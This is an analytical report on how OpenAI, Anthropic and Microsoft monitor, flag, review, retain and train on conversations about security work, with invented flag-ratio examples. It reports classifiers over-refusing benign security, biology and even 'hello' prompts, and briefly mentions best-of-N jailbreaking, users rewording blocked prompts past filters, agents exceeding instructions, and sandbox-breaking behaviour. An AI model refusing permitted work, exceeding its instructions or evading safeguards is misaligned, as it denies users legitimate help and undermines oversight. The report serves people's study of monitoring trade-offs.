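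The system's overall detection rate for cybersecurity, 80.6%, is barely higher than its rate for answers. If "overall" counts cases caught through either the prompt or the answer, and if the two kinds of miss were independent, the rate should have been about 95%. The gap suggests that the cases the system misses in the prompt are mostly ones it also misses in the answer, so checking the prompt as well as the answer adds little.

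OpenAI gave no precision figure this time, so the February figures are its most recent for cyber monitoring in these system cards. It did report that Sol's cyber safeguards block roughly ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those of earlier models. Better detection can hardly explain all of that increase, because a monitor that already caught most risky content could not catch ten times as much of it. Part of the increase may come from OpenAI now blocking content that it often flagged or rerouted with earlier models. A broader definition of risk, more false positives or more risky traffic could also contribute. OpenAI acknowledges that the measures can create friction for benign users, and it lets people in ChatGPT and its programming tool, Codex, retry a blocked prompt on a less capable model.

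### Closer monitoring of some accounts in GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's September 2026 safeguards for GPT-6 Astra differ more from user to user. The topic classifiers still scan all conversations, and the reasoning model examines only what at least one of them flags. But for accounts it assesses as higher risk, OpenAI has supplemented the stricter refusals by "expanding" the context of its monitoring. It does not explain what that involves. The most likely meaning is that the monitor reads more of the surrounding conversation, or several sessions together, because OpenAI warns in its threat model for Astra that a user can combine individually permissible steps across sessions, accounts, products and tools.

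More context could help an innocent researcher. It is hard to tell someone's purpose from a crash log alone, but the full conversation might include a draft report to the library's maintainer. More context could also hurt the researcher if weeks of separate questions, read together, resemble an attack campaign. Either way, OpenAI analyzes more unpublished work from a researcher whose account it has rated as higher risk than from a colleague with a clean record. Closer monitoring also creates more chances for the account to be flagged again, which could keep the rating high.

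These changes do not apply to every new OpenAI model. OpenAI gave the cheaper GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna the safeguards it had built for the corresponding GPT-5.6 models. Two researchers asking the same question may therefore face different monitoring if one uses a cheaper model.

Astra has a separate monitor for misbehaviour by the AI agent rather than the user. It examines the agent's reasoning and actions for signs that it has gone beyond its instructions, for example by transferring sensitive data without permission or making destructive changes the user did not request. If it detects a potentially severe problem, it can automatically pause or end the conversation. Security work seems likely to trigger this monitor fairly often, because an agent testing an exploit does things that would be alarming in most other settings, but an interruption does not imply that the researcher did anything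 wrong.

Business customers can have OpenAI alert their own security teams to possible misbehaviour by agents, which can bring in another reader. A researcher's employer could then start investigating work on an unpatched vulnerability that the researcher had discussed with only one or two colleagues. Whether that matters depends on how widely the employer shares such alerts.

OpenAI tightened access again with two newer models, described in its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (November 17, 2026). The newsletter writer thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's plan to offer reduced cybersecurity refusals at launch only to a smaller group with separate approval, under a setting called Daybreak Red. OpenAI still monitors people with trusted access. It also changed how both models handle high-risk requests after finding that they had become easier to manipulate, and it expanded its monitoring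 for misbehaving agents.

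## How much more often security work is flagged

Two ratios describe how much extra exposure security work brings. The flag ratio is the chance that a monitor flags an innocent security conversation, divided by the chance that it flags an innocent ordinary one. The review ratio is the chance that a person at the provider reads an innocent security conversation, divided by the chance that a person there reads an innocent ordinary one.

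If people read only flagged conversations, the two ratios are related:

review ratio = flag ratio × (share of innocent security flags that people read / share of innocent ordinary flags that people read)

The two ratios are equal if reviewers choose at random which flags to review. No provider appears to have published either ratio, but a hypothetical example can show what they depend on.

### An invented example

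Suppose a provider handles 1,000,000 conversations. Of these, 30,000 concern security, and 300 of those are malicious. Its monitor has two stages, like OpenAI's. First, a topic classifier passes on 90% of the security conversations and 1% of the rest. A reasoning model then flags 80% of the malicious conversations it receives, 5% of the harmless security ones and 0.1% of those on other topics.

| | Conversations | Reach the reasoning model | Flagged (rounded) |
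|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | 300 | 270 | 216 |
| Innocent security | 29,700 | 26,730 | 1,337 |
| Ordinary | 970,000 | 9,700 | 10 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 36,700 | 1,562 |

Only 14% of the flagged conversations are malicious, and nearly all the rest are innocent security work. Ordinary conversations make up 97% of the traffic but less than 1% of the flags.

The monitor flags 4.5% of innocent security conversations (90% × 5%) and 0.001% of ordinary ones (1% × 0.1%), so the flag ratio is 4,500. If reviewers read a random tenth of all flagged conversations, the review ratio is also 4,500, and each innocent security conversation has a 0.45% chance of being read. Over 200 such conversations, the chance that a reviewer reads at least one is about 59% (1 − 0.9955<sup>200</sup>). Over 200 ordinary conversations, it is about 1 in 5,000.

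The 59% estimate assumes that flags are independent, which is unlikely for a researcher who spends weeks on one bug. Suppose instead that the 200 conversations belong to ten projects of 20 conversations each, and that the monitor flags either all of a project or none of it. The chance that a person reads any of them falls to 33%. But the average number of conversations read stays the same, so a researcher whose work is read has more of it exposed, an average of 2.7 conversations instead of 1.5, often about the same bug.

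### Changing the assumptions

Security text is flagged 4,500 times as often as ordinary text because the topic classifier is 90 times as likely to pass it on to the reasoning model, which then flags it 50 times as often. The number of attackers doesn't change this ratio, though it does affect precision.

The least plausible assumption may be that the reasoning model flags only 0.1% of the ordinary text it receives. The topic classifier passed that text on because it looked like security text, so the reasoning model might well flag more of it for the same reason. The example also leaves out the provider's monitors for other misuse, such as fraud, which flag ordinary conversations too.

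| Change to the example | Innocent security flagged | Innocent ordinary flagged | Flag ratio | Chance of a human reader in 200 security conversations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.5% | 0.001% | 4,500 | 59% |
| Reasoning model flags 1% of the ordinary text it receives | 4.5% | 0.01% | 450 | 59% |
| Topic classifier passes on 5% of ordinary text | 4.5% | 0.005% | 900 | 59% |
| Reasoning model flags 1% of the innocent security text it receives | 0.9% | 0.001% | 900 | 16% |
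| The three changes above together | 0.9% | 0.05% | 18 | 16% |
| Other monitors also flag 0.05% of all innocent conversations | 4.55% | 0.051% | 89 | 60% |
| Reviewers read 1% of flags instead of 10% | 4.5% | 0.001% | 4,500 | 9% |

The flag ratio depends heavily on how often monitors flag ordinary conversations, a tiny rate that outsiders can't measure. The researcher's own risk hardly depends on that rate. Counting other monitors cuts the ratio from 4,500 to 89 but slightly raises the researcher's risk. For a researcher deciding what to paste into a chat, the last column matters more than the ratio.

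### If reviewers choose what to read

Providers have good reason to prioritize flags for review rather than pick them at random. Suppose the reasoning model also rates severity, and marks as severe half of the malicious flags, 5% of the innocent security flags and 1% of the ordinary ones. Reviewers who read only the severe flags would open about 175 conversations, slightly more than the 156 in a random tenth of all flags, but 62% of those conversations would be malicious, compared with 14% in the random sample.

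This lowers the chance that someone reads at least one of the average researcher's 200 conversations from 59% to 36%. Ordinary users benefit even more, so the review ratio rises to 22,500. Researchers who write exploits are much more likely than the average researcher to have a conversation read, because their innocent work looks severe. If the model rated half of such a researcher's flags as severe, the chance would be 99%.

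If reviewers instead open an account only after it has collected ten flags in 200 conversations, a researcher with a 4.5% flag rate has a 41% chance of reaching ten, while an ordinary user's chance is practically zero. At one fifth of that flag rate, 0.9%, the researcher's chance is about 1 in 60,000. On these assumptions, a threshold protects anyone whose work is even moderately less suspicious.

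That protection depends on conversations being flagged independently. If the monitor instead flags whole projects of 20 conversations, one flagged project is enough to reach the ten-flag threshold. The researcher with the 4.5% rate then has a 37% chance of reaching it, and the researcher with the 0.9% rate has an 8.6% chance, compared with 1 in 60,000 if flags are independent. The real pattern is probably somewhere between independent flags and whole-project flags.

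### Published block rates

Anthropic has published more figures than OpenAI, but its figures count blocks and fallbacks to weaker models, not all flags. When Anthropic launched Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, it reported that the model's safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. That figure combines cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (using a model's answers to train a competing model). It includes requests Anthropic meant to stop as well as those caught by mistake, and it counts a session with one fallback the same as a session with fifty.

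An average over all users is a poor guide to the rate for security researchers. If security accounted for 3% of sessions, as in the invented example, all of those sessions could have triggered a fallback and the overall figure could still be below 5%. SecurityBrief US quotes a practitioner who took the figure for "a roughly 5% false-positive rate" and who found in their own tests that legitimate security prompts triggered the safeguards significantly more often. That result is compatible with the overall figure because the practitioner tested only security prompts.

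OpenAI gave a vaguer estimate when it began rerouting suspicious requests away from GPT-5.3-Codex in early 2026, saying it expected the change to affect "a very small portion of traffic". Security work is also a small portion of traffic, so this estimate too is compatible with frequent rerouting for people who do it.

The rate also depends heavily on the kind of work. According to The Decoder, the independent tester Artificial Analysis found that Fable 5 fell back or refused on 8% to 9% of its tasks, mostly scientific ones. The classifiers triggered far more often on Frontier-Bench, a set of difficult programming tasks. thezvi's *Claude Opus 5* reports that the rate there fell from 42% to 5% with Opus 5's narrower safeguards. That 88% drop is close to the 85% Anthropic forecast in *Introducing Claude Opus 5*. Frontier-Bench tests programming skill, so most of those interventions were presumably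 false alarms. Long tasks also give a classifier many chances to trigger.

Anthropic has since reported reductions in flagging, but not the underlying rates. According to its *Made with Fable 5.1*, published on 1 September, the new cyber safeguards blocked 60% fewer false positives than before, and users of Claude Code, its programming tool, could expect about 60% fewer cyber interventions per session than with Fable 5's previous safeguards. Part of the reduction came from a policy change that allowed Fable 5.1 to look for vulnerabilities. Part may also have reversed an earlier increase, of unreported size, after a classifier that Anthropic added in July flagged more benign coding and debugging.

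Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* that cyber blocks fell by about another 60% in November with Fable 5.2, compared with Fable 5.1. Two successive cuts of 60% would leave 16% of the original number, but this is only a rough guide because Anthropic measured the September change in Claude Code and the November change across three products. The researcher with the image library should therefore see far fewer interruptions than in June, but nobody outside Anthropic can say whether one session in five is interrupted or one in a hundred.

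The November figures allow an estimate of how much of the blocking concerned security. Blocks fell by about 55% overall, 60% for cybersecurity and 40% for biology. If those were the only two categories, cybersecurity accounted for about three quarters of Fable 5.1's blocks, because falls of 60% and 40% average 55% only at that share. Because all three figures are rounded, the true share could be anywhere from about half to nearly all.

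This share, combined with a guess about how much of the traffic concerns security, gives a very rough ratio of block rates. If security made up 3% of Fable 5.1's conversations and three quarters of its blocks, it was blocked at about 97 times the rate of everything else. If it made up 10% of conversations, the ratio would be 27. Both figures include malicious requests and assume that every cyber block occurred in a security conversation, though some certainly occurred in ordinary programming. But the comparison group includes biology, which Anthropic blocks heavily, and excluding it would raise the ratio. Security work was probably blocked at least ten times as often as recipes and office letters, and perhaps hundreds of times as often.

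Safeguards on newer models do not always block less security work. Anthropic released Opus 5.5 in September with the same cyber policy as Opus 5, but Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model describes a "temporarily wider safety margin" against attempts to bypass the safeguards while the company works to reduce the classifiers' false positive rate. Help Net Security's *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts costs and adds safeguards for autonomous AI* (2026) reports that most cybersecurity tasks go to the older Opus 4.8. The restrictions come from the production safeguards. In tests without them, Opus 5.5 helped with benign and dual-use security tasks more often than any other model Anthropic evaluated.

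Biology has the same problem, and it may have been worse there than in security over the summer. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) acknowledges that the company launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked, and reports that an August update cut biology fallbacks by about 85%.

### Complaints from researchers

Researchers' complaints give some idea of which work the classifiers stopped. *Cybersecurity researchers aren’t happy about the guardrails on Anthropic’s Fable* (Franceschi-Bicchierai, 2026), published the day after Fable 5's launch, quoted Valentina Palmiotti of IBM X-Force, who said that the model rejected anything even tangentially related to security, including a request to read a blog post. Matt Suiche, of the security startup Tolmo, said that asking for secure code was enough to downgrade a user to the weaker model. CSO reports that routine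 incident response, detection and forensic work was rerouted in the first tests by Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, which trains security professionals.

These were mostly mistakes by Anthropic's own standards. In July, Anthropic listed secure coding and incident response as benign uses that the classifiers are not meant to block. It also admitted to blocking "a large fraction" of low-risk dual-use requests as part of its safety margin. A researcher who scans public systems or looks for flaws that other tools can already find can therefore expect frequent blocks, even though Anthropic doesn't consider such work highly concerning.

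According to SC Media, the safeguards screen the model's internal activations for signs of misuse, then pass suspicious traffic to a classifier that makes the final decision. Suiche thought they reacted to keywords, and such a system could still behave much like a keyword filter if its designers made it cautious enough. Suiche also defended the caution, saying that at launch it was better to catch too many people than too few.

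Complaints had begun before Fable 5. In April 2026, Graham Helton asked Claude Code about new configuration options for git hooks, small programs that the version-control tool git runs automatically. Helton (2026) writes in *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content* that the system blocked the request as an apparent violation of the Usage Policy. SC Media's *Anthropic's Opus 4.7 safeguards reportedly hinder legitimate use, sparking user complaints* counts more than 30 reports of such false alarms that month on GitHub, where Claude Code's users file bugs. Some concerned teaching material for cybersecurity labs, but others concerned structural biology or prompts in Russian.

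A few dozen reports cannot establish a rate. The news story *It blocked us at 'hello' Anthropic Fable 5 refusing innocuous prompts* puts the number of users at 18 to 30 million, so even a rare error would produce many complaints. It describes a report from Mike Famulare, a disease modeller, whose sessions switched to the weaker model on almost every first message, including one containing only "hello!". That message has nothing to do with security, so some errors must have causes other than the subject of the conversation.

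The complaints had commercial consequences. Joseph Perla, the founder of a company that routes requests between AI models, said in Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) that his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of the interventions. Anthropic therefore has more business reason to reduce blocks that users notice than to reduce silent flags.

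Complaints also can't show how often people read conversations. Users complain about the blocks, fallback notices and error messages they see. A researcher usually wouldn't know that a reviewer had opened their conversation after a silent flag. Anthropic may therefore attract more complaints than a provider that flags silently, even if both flag the same work.

### An early comparison of flags

The only published comparison of actual flags across topics comes from *Clio* (2024), in which Tamkin, McCain and colleagues describe an Anthropic system that uses AI models to group conversations by subject. They had Claude 3.5 Sonnet rate a random sample of Claude.ai conversations from 1 to 5 for how concerning each one was. They then compared each group's average rating with the share of its conversations that Anthropic's safety classifiers had flagged. A group with many flags but a low rating was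 a likely source of false positives.

The two measures agreed fairly well, with a correlation of 0.71. The exceptions included several groups of programming questions, "often adjacent to security or networking", that the classifiers wrongly flagged. The classifiers also often flagged discussions of combat statistics in the game Dungeons & Dragons and requests for help with résumés, perhaps because résumés contain the kind of personal details that appear in attempts to track someone.

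Tamkin and colleagues gave no false positive rate for any of these groups, so a flag ratio can't be calculated from their results. Judging by the résumés and the game, ordinary conversations may also be flagged more often than the invented 0.001%, at least by general safety classifiers. And because the researchers treated an AI model's rating as correct, they would have missed false positives wherever the model made the same mistake about security work as the classifiers. Anthropic has since replaced both the models and the safeguards.

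Outsiders can measure part of the ratio. In a small test of Fable 5, seconds0 submitted 120 harmless multiple-choice exam questions, 15 from each of eight subjects. The classifier blocked all 15 questions on high-school biology and 11 of the 15 on virology, but none of the 45 on mathematics, philosophy and econometrics. The same method would work for security. But with no blocks in 45 questions, the true rate could still be as high as about 6%, and confirming a rate as low as 1 in 100,000 would take about 300,000 ordinary questions with no blocks. Only a provider has data on that scale, and an outside test would still miss silent flags.

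### Human review by topic

No provider appears to have published how often people review conversations on security or any other topic. Neither OpenAI's precision figures nor Anthropic's block rates include this rate.

Anthropic should be able to count at least some of the times people read users' conversations. When it introduced 30-day storage for its Mythos-class models in June, it promised to log all human access to the stored data, so it could sort the logged conversations by topic. It has published a figure for a single topic before. According to Fortune (2026), it estimated that Fable 5's restrictions on developing advanced AI models would affect about 0.03% of traffic. To calculate the review ratio, it would also have to judge which of the logged conversations were innocent. Reviewers could record that judgment after reading each conversation.

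Without such figures, the rules are the only basis for inferring the review ratio. OpenAI's account thresholds mostly protect users with isolated flags from review, so the review ratio for cyber monitoring is probably higher than the flag ratio. Across all of a provider's monitors, the review ratio could be lower than the flag ratio if reviewers prioritize child safety or threats of violence and leave most cyber flags to automated analysis.

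## Who may read a flagged conversation

Who may read a flagged conversation depends on the type of account as well as the company. A researcher who pastes the crash log into a personal ChatGPT account accepts a different set of possible readers than a colleague who sends it through OpenAI's API. The table gives the default terms for customers who have not arranged ZDR or other special treatment. The Azure row follows Microsoft's documentation from July 2025.

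| Account | Why a person may read | Who may read | How long the text lasts | Use in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude, personal | Enforcing the Usage Policy; feedback from the user | Designated safety staff; policy also lets outside firms help investigate | Flagged text up to 2 years, scores up to 7 | Flagged text yes, even after an opt-out |
| Claude API and business plans | Safety or policy investigation; incident affecting the customer | Anthropic staff | Flagged text up to 2 years, scores up to 7 | API text only with the customer's permission |
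| ChatGPT, personal | Abuse or security investigation; support; legal matters; model improvement | Authorised staff and service providers | Until the user deletes it, then up to 30 days; longer for security or legal reasons | Yes, unless the user opts out |
| OpenAI API | Abuse investigation; engineering support; legal compliance | Authorised staff and contractors | Usually up to 30 days; longer if the law or the prevention of harm requires it | Only if the customer opts in |
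| ChatGPT Enterprise | Incidents; recovering a chat with permission; legal requirements | Authorised staff | Depends on the customer's retention policy | Only if the customer opts in |
| OpenAI models on Azure | Automated review is unsure or unavailable | Authorised Microsoft staff | Automated review stores nothing; Microsoft may store text for human review | Automated review does not use it for training |

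The company that sells access to a model does not always process the text. According to Anthropic's *API and data retention*, Anthropic processes the data when a customer uses Claude through Microsoft's Foundry, while Amazon processes it when a customer uses Claude through Amazon's Bedrock. Google Cloud offers one version of Claude that Google manages and another that Anthropic manages, so two researchers who use Claude on Google Cloud may be subject to different companies' rules.

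### What lets a person open a conversation

By default, Anthropic bars its employees from reading conversations on personal accounts, unless the user agrees to share a conversation as feedback or someone needs to review it to enforce the Usage Policy. A flag is the most likely reason for an enforcement review, but the rule doesn't require a flag, so a complaint from outside the company could presumably justify a review too.

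OpenAI lets people read content from personal accounts to investigate abuse or a security incident, to provide support, to handle legal matters, and, unless the user has opted out, to improve its models. It asks users not to enter sensitive information that they "would not want reviewed or used". A researcher who followed that advice literally could not discuss an unpatched vulnerability on a personal account.

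OpenAI's business terms vary by plan. For the API, employees may read stored data to investigate possible abuse, provide engineering support or comply with the law, according to terms archived by ConductAtlas in July 2026. For ChatGPT Enterprise, the privacy-software company Usercentrics lists only three reasons for access: resolving incidents, recovering a conversation with the customer's permission, and meeting legal requirements. The list omits abuse investigation, although "incidents" could include abuse. It may also be out of date, since Usercentrics refers to another plan by its old name, ChatGPT Team. If the list is complete and still current, a company whose researchers use ChatGPT Enterprise has somewhat better protection than one that uses the API on default terms.

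On Azure, Microsoft may have an employee review a conversation when its automated review cannot classify a complex case with enough confidence or is unavailable. Employees could therefore be more likely to read the conversations of honest researchers than those of obvious criminals. An AI reviewer can confidently classify a request for ransomware as abuse and a tax question as harmless, but an exploit for the image library is harder to judge.

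Microsoft also looks for signs of intent in patterns of use, such as repeated attempts to get around a model's safeguards. A researcher who rewords a blocked question five times to get it past the filter may produce a similar pattern.

### Employees, contractors and other outsiders

People outside OpenAI may read a flagged ChatGPT conversation. The company allows "trusted service providers" to read content from personal accounts for the same reasons as its own staff, and it may send them selected portions for safety purposes or for data annotation (labelling text). It also gives specialised contractors access to API data. Both groups have confidentiality obligations.

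OpenAI has widened its permitted reasons for reading API data. Its *API data usage policies* (2023) allowed employees and contractors to read the data "solely to investigate and verify suspected abuse". OpenAI has since added engineering support and legal compliance.

Anthropic says that the reviewers of personal accounts are designated members of its own Trust & Safety team. ConductAtlas compared the January version of Anthropic's privacy policy with the one that took effect on 8 July 2026, and found that the new version also lets Anthropic share personal data with service providers to investigate security issues, abuse and Usage Policy violations. This wording would allow outside reviewers, but it is not evidence that Anthropic uses any.

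Anthropic's list of outside data processors, which ConductAtlas also archived in July, includes four firms that detect fraud and abuse, two of which also verify identities. Anthropic does not describe any of the four as reviewing conversations. The list also includes user-support firms in the United States, South Africa and Canada, so a researcher who writes to support about a mistaken flag may be describing the bug to someone outside Anthropic.

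Only authorised Microsoft employees may carry out human review for abuse on Azure. OpenAI's staff and contractors take no part, even when the customer is using an OpenAI model.

Each outside firm adds people and computers that could leak the bug, even if its contractors are as careful as employees. Confidentiality obligations may let a company claim damages after a leak, but by then attackers could already have the details.

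Anthropic's July policy also allows it to share personal data with authorities or other third parties if it believes in good faith that this is reasonably necessary to prevent serious harm to people or property. The January version mentioned people's health and safety but not serious harm to property. A severe flaw in a widely used software library could plausibly meet the new test. Anthropic might then feel entitled to warn the maintainer or a government agency before the researcher does.

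### Controls on reviewers

OpenAI restricts access to people who need it for their work, logs every access and requires security and privacy training beforehand. Microsoft's reviewers must use secure access workstations, which are locked-down computers for sensitive tasks, and get "just-in-time" approval from a team manager, granted for a particular need rather than as standing access. Controls like these reduce the number of people who can browse stored conversations and make unauthorised reading easier to detect, but they don't hide any part of a conversation from an approved reviewer.

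Reviewers' locations also differ by provider. For Azure resources in the European Economic Area, Microsoft uses reviewers located there. Anthropic stores business customers' data in the United States, and its *Where are your servers located?* says that safety-related review may take place in any country where the company or its affiliates operate. A European employer that forbids sending unpublished vulnerabilities abroad would have to consider this.

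Anthropic's *Access Transparency* describes a record that eligible organisations using the company's API can receive each time a person at Anthropic views their prompts or responses. The record gives the time, the message, the reviewer's department and a reason such as "safety review", but not the reviewer's name. It arrives within two business days of the viewing, too late for the customer to object beforehand. Personal accounts, seats on Anthropic's Enterprise plan and conversations in its developer console are not eligible, so many individual researchers could not get these records.

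These records could also supply some of the missing figures on human review by topic. A customer could match the message identifiers to its own logs and count how many of the messages concerned security. Suppose reviewers had opened 3 of a company's 2,000 security conversations and none of its 20,000 others. If reviewers were equally likely to open either kind, and the three came from unrelated cases, the chance that all three would concern security would be less than 1 in 1,000. The company would have good evidence that reviewers were more likely to open its security conversations, though the same might not be true for other customers.

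### How long flagged text lasts

Anthropic keeps flagged prompts and responses for up to two years, and the scores its classifiers gave them for up to seven. Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* gives these periods for personal accounts, and *How long do you store my organization's data?* gives the same ones for businesses. The business article says unflagged API text is automatically deleted within 30 days, with some exceptions, while the developer documentation says conversation content is not retained by default, except for certain models. Under either policy description, a flag can extend how long Anthropic keeps the researcher's crash log from a month or less to up to two years.

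The longer period applies when Anthropic's automated systems flag a conversation "as violating our Usage Policy", even if no person has confirmed the flag. It is unclear whether this includes every cyber flag, since Anthropic also blocks some work that the policy permits, such as exploit development for a bug bounty. A narrow reading would exclude such work from the two-year rule. The developer documentation is broader and refers to a chat or session that Anthropic's systems have flagged. Researchers would be prudent to assume that any flag could trigger the longer period.

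Anthropic does not commit in these documents to deleting the text sooner if a reviewer finds that the monitor was wrong, although "up to" two years allows it to. It also reserves the right to keep conversations as necessary to combat violations, without giving a limit. The classification scores threaten the bug's secrecy less, because they presumably contain no technical details. They could still show, seven years later, that the researcher's conversation looked like an attack.

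OpenAI has a shorter default, keeping API abuse-monitoring logs for up to 30 days, but it sets no fixed limit when the law requires longer storage or when OpenAI considers it reasonably necessary to protect its services or third parties from harm. An exploit for a widely used library might qualify. In 2023, the only exception OpenAI gave was for legal requirements. One sentence on its enterprise privacy page still gave only that exception in July 2026, so a customer who read only that sentence would underestimate how long OpenAI may keep flagged text.

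The logs can also include the output of OpenAI's classifiers, perhaps with the reasoning model's written explanations. Some API features store conversations for the customer's own use, in some cases until the customer deletes them. A researcher who builds a tool on one of these features can't assume the crash log will be deleted after 30 days.

### Flagged text as training data

Personal users of Claude can opt out of having their conversations used to train Anthropic's models, but the opt-out does not fully cover flagged conversations. Under the July privacy policy, Anthropic will still use flagged conversations "for model improvement" to detect harmful content better, enforce its policies or advance AI safety research.

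Anthropic's descriptions of this exception differ in scope. *I would like to input sensitive data into my chats with Claude* refers to improving the company's internal trust and safety models, which suggests classifiers. A separate page on how Anthropic trains Claude lists text flagged for violating the Usage Policy among its sources of training data. It is therefore unclear whether a flagged exploit could help train only these classifiers or Claude as well.

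A classifier trained on a flagged conversation is unlikely to reveal an exploit from it, because a classifier normally returns only a label or a score. A chat model can sometimes reproduce passages from its training data, a risk Anthropic reduces by removing duplicates, among other methods. Many months may also pass between a conversation and the release of a model trained on it. By then the maintainer will often have fixed the bug, though some systems will still run the old version.

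Researchers might also benefit from this exception. Wrongly flagged conversations, once their labels are corrected, are good examples for training the next monitor to tell a crash investigation from an attack. Anthropic would have fewer of these examples if it trained only on conversations from users who opted in.

Business customers have stronger protection from training. Anthropic promises never to train models on retained API data without the customer's express permission. OpenAI doesn't train on data from its API or business versions of ChatGPT by default. It lets personal users opt out, and its page on consumer data describes no separate exception for flagged chats.

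### Review for quality

People may also read conversations that no monitor has flagged. Safety reviewers investigate possible misuse and may act against an account, while quality reviewers judge how well a model answered so that the company can train a better one. During Claude's training, for example, human reviewers compare several responses to the same prompt for accuracy, helpfulness and safety.

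OpenAI lets staff and service providers read personal chats to improve its models, which covers this kind of work. Anthropic does this work with conversations from users who have allowed training. It first separates each conversation from the user's identity, limits access to a few people involved in training, and uses tools to filter or obscure sensitive data.

Those steps protect the researcher's identity better than the details of the bug. A crash log without a name or email address still identifies the library and the faulty function. Filters designed to find bank details or home addresses may miss information about an unpatched vulnerability.

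Quality review also changes the comparison between security researchers and other users. In the earlier invented example, reviewers read 0.45% of innocent security conversations and 0.0001% of ordinary ones, a ratio of 4,500. Suppose that other staff also read a random 0.1% of all conversations to judge their quality:

| | Innocent security | Innocent ordinary | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety review only | 0.45% | 0.0001% | 4,500 |
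| Safety and quality review | 0.55% | 0.1001% | 5.5 |

The ratio falls steeply even though the researcher's risk has gone up. If both users then opt out of training and the provider stops reading their chats for quality, the ordinary user avoids almost all human reading, while the researcher avoids less than a fifth. An opt-out that works well for most people can therefore do little for someone whose chats are read mainly for safety review.

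### What deletion and private modes leave in place

Deleting a chat removes it from the user's history immediately and, in most cases, from the provider's systems within 30 days. A reviewer could still open it until then. Anthropic can keep flagged text for longer, and OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT* allows the company to keep deleted chats for security or legal reasons, or if it has already separated them from the user's account. Deleting a ChatGPT conversation also doesn't delete files the user saved separately to the Library, so if the researcher uploaded the malformed image that causes the crash, a copy may remain there.

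Private modes mainly keep conversations out of the user's history and out of training. Anthropic deletes business customers' incognito chats within 30 days unless its systems flag them as a policy violation. OpenAI's *Temporary chat in ChatGPT* allows the company to keep a copy for up to 30 days for safety purposes. OpenAI's *If I disable history, what happens when the conversation closes?* describes similar terms for chats with history turned off and adds that OpenAI will review them only when it needs to monitor for abuse. A temporary chat avoids quality review for training, but it may still be read to monitor for abuse, which is the kind of review security work is most likely to attract.

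An employer may also be able to read a temporary chat. OpenAI gives eligible Enterprise customers access to their employees' temporary chats for 30 days through a compliance tool, even if the customer has set a different retention period for other conversations. A researcher working on a bug that only part of the security team knows about may therefore expose it to colleagues who administer the tool.

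When a user turns off training, Anthropic stops using their past and future chats for new training, but it doesn't remove those chats from models it has already trained or from training already in progress. If the user had allowed training, Anthropic may keep de-identified copies of chats for up to five years.

Giving feedback can undo some of these protections. If Fable 5 wrongly refuses to discuss the image library, the researcher might click the thumbs-down button to report the mistake. Anthropic may then store the whole conversation for five years, let employees read it, and use it to improve its models, even if the researcher has opted out of training and no monitor flagged it.

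## Zero data retention and its exceptions

Under zero data retention (ZDR), automated checks still run while the model answers a request, but the provider keeps no text for its staff to review later. A reviewer who checked the researcher's account a week later would find no crash log.

Without retained data, the provider can't compare requests with one another. Anthropic gives the example of best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt, hoping that one will get past the safeguards. Larger operations can be even more spread out. Help Net Security's *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (2026) describes one against roughly 50 organisations, in which an AI agent delegated attack tasks to other agents and kept stolen credentials from one session to the next. Stolen API keys are also hard to spot, because each of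 the thief's requests looks ordinary on its own.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that one user in 10,000 is an attacker, and that a certain kind of request is 1.5 times as likely to come from an attacker as from anyone else. After one such request, the chance that the user is an attacker is about 0.015%. After 20, if each counts as independent evidence, it is about 25%, because 1.5<sup>20</sup> is roughly 3,300. A monitor that checks each request alone never gets above 0.015%. The researcher's 20 messages about the image library would raise suspicion in the same way, so ZDR also prevents some flags on innocent people.

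### What ordinary ZDR leaves out

Zero data retention (ZDR) does not always cover flagged text. Classifiers run before the provider discards a conversation, so the provider can keep anything they flag. Anthropic, for example, can store flagged text for up to two years even with ZDR in place. This exception could remove much of ZDR's benefit for security researchers, because their unflagged conversations were unlikely to reach a safety reviewer anyway.

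OpenAI makes a much narrower exception. According to OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), its staff don't get access to a ZDR customer's text even when a monitor flags it. But OpenAI keeps images flagged as possible child sexual abuse material for manual review, because US law requires it to report such material.

Some features also store data even when a customer has ZDR. Anthropic's Files API keeps an uploaded file until the customer deletes it or it expires, and the containers in which Claude runs code can hold data for up to 30 days. If the researcher uploads the malformed image and asks Claude to run the library on it, both may contain what someone would need to reproduce the crash. Anthropic warns customers not to rely on the API to block such features, so the researcher might not notice that the request fell outside ZDR. OpenAI's ZDR also excludes file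 storage and batch processing.

### Anthropic's 30-day rule

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic introduced a 30-day storage rule for its Mythos-class models, including Fable 5. The rule applied even to organisations that had ZDR for Anthropic's other models. It didn't change personal accounts, because Anthropic already stored their conversations. A company could turn on storage for one workspace and keep ZDR in the others. The researcher's employer could therefore have kept the image library work under ZDR with an Opus model but not with Fable 5.

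Anthropic let only a small group of approved reviewers open stored data flagged for serious harm, using tools that prevented export and download (Lutkus, 2026, *If You Work in Law, Healthcare, or Finance*). It records each access in a log that the reviewers cannot change. These controls would make it hard to steal a bank's customer list, but they protect a vulnerability less well, since a reviewer may be able to remember the name of a library, the faulty function and the kind of input that breaks it.

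Anthropic may also have widened the grounds for review since June. Lutkus wrote of serious harm, but Anthropic's article on the rule now gives content flagged "for potential harm" as an example of what a reviewer may open. An exploit is potentially harmful almost by definition, even if its author plans to send it only to the library's maintainer.

The choice of 30 days is also hard to assess. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* (2026) points out that Anthropic argued for storing data for "a meaningful period of time" but did not show that detection required 30 days.

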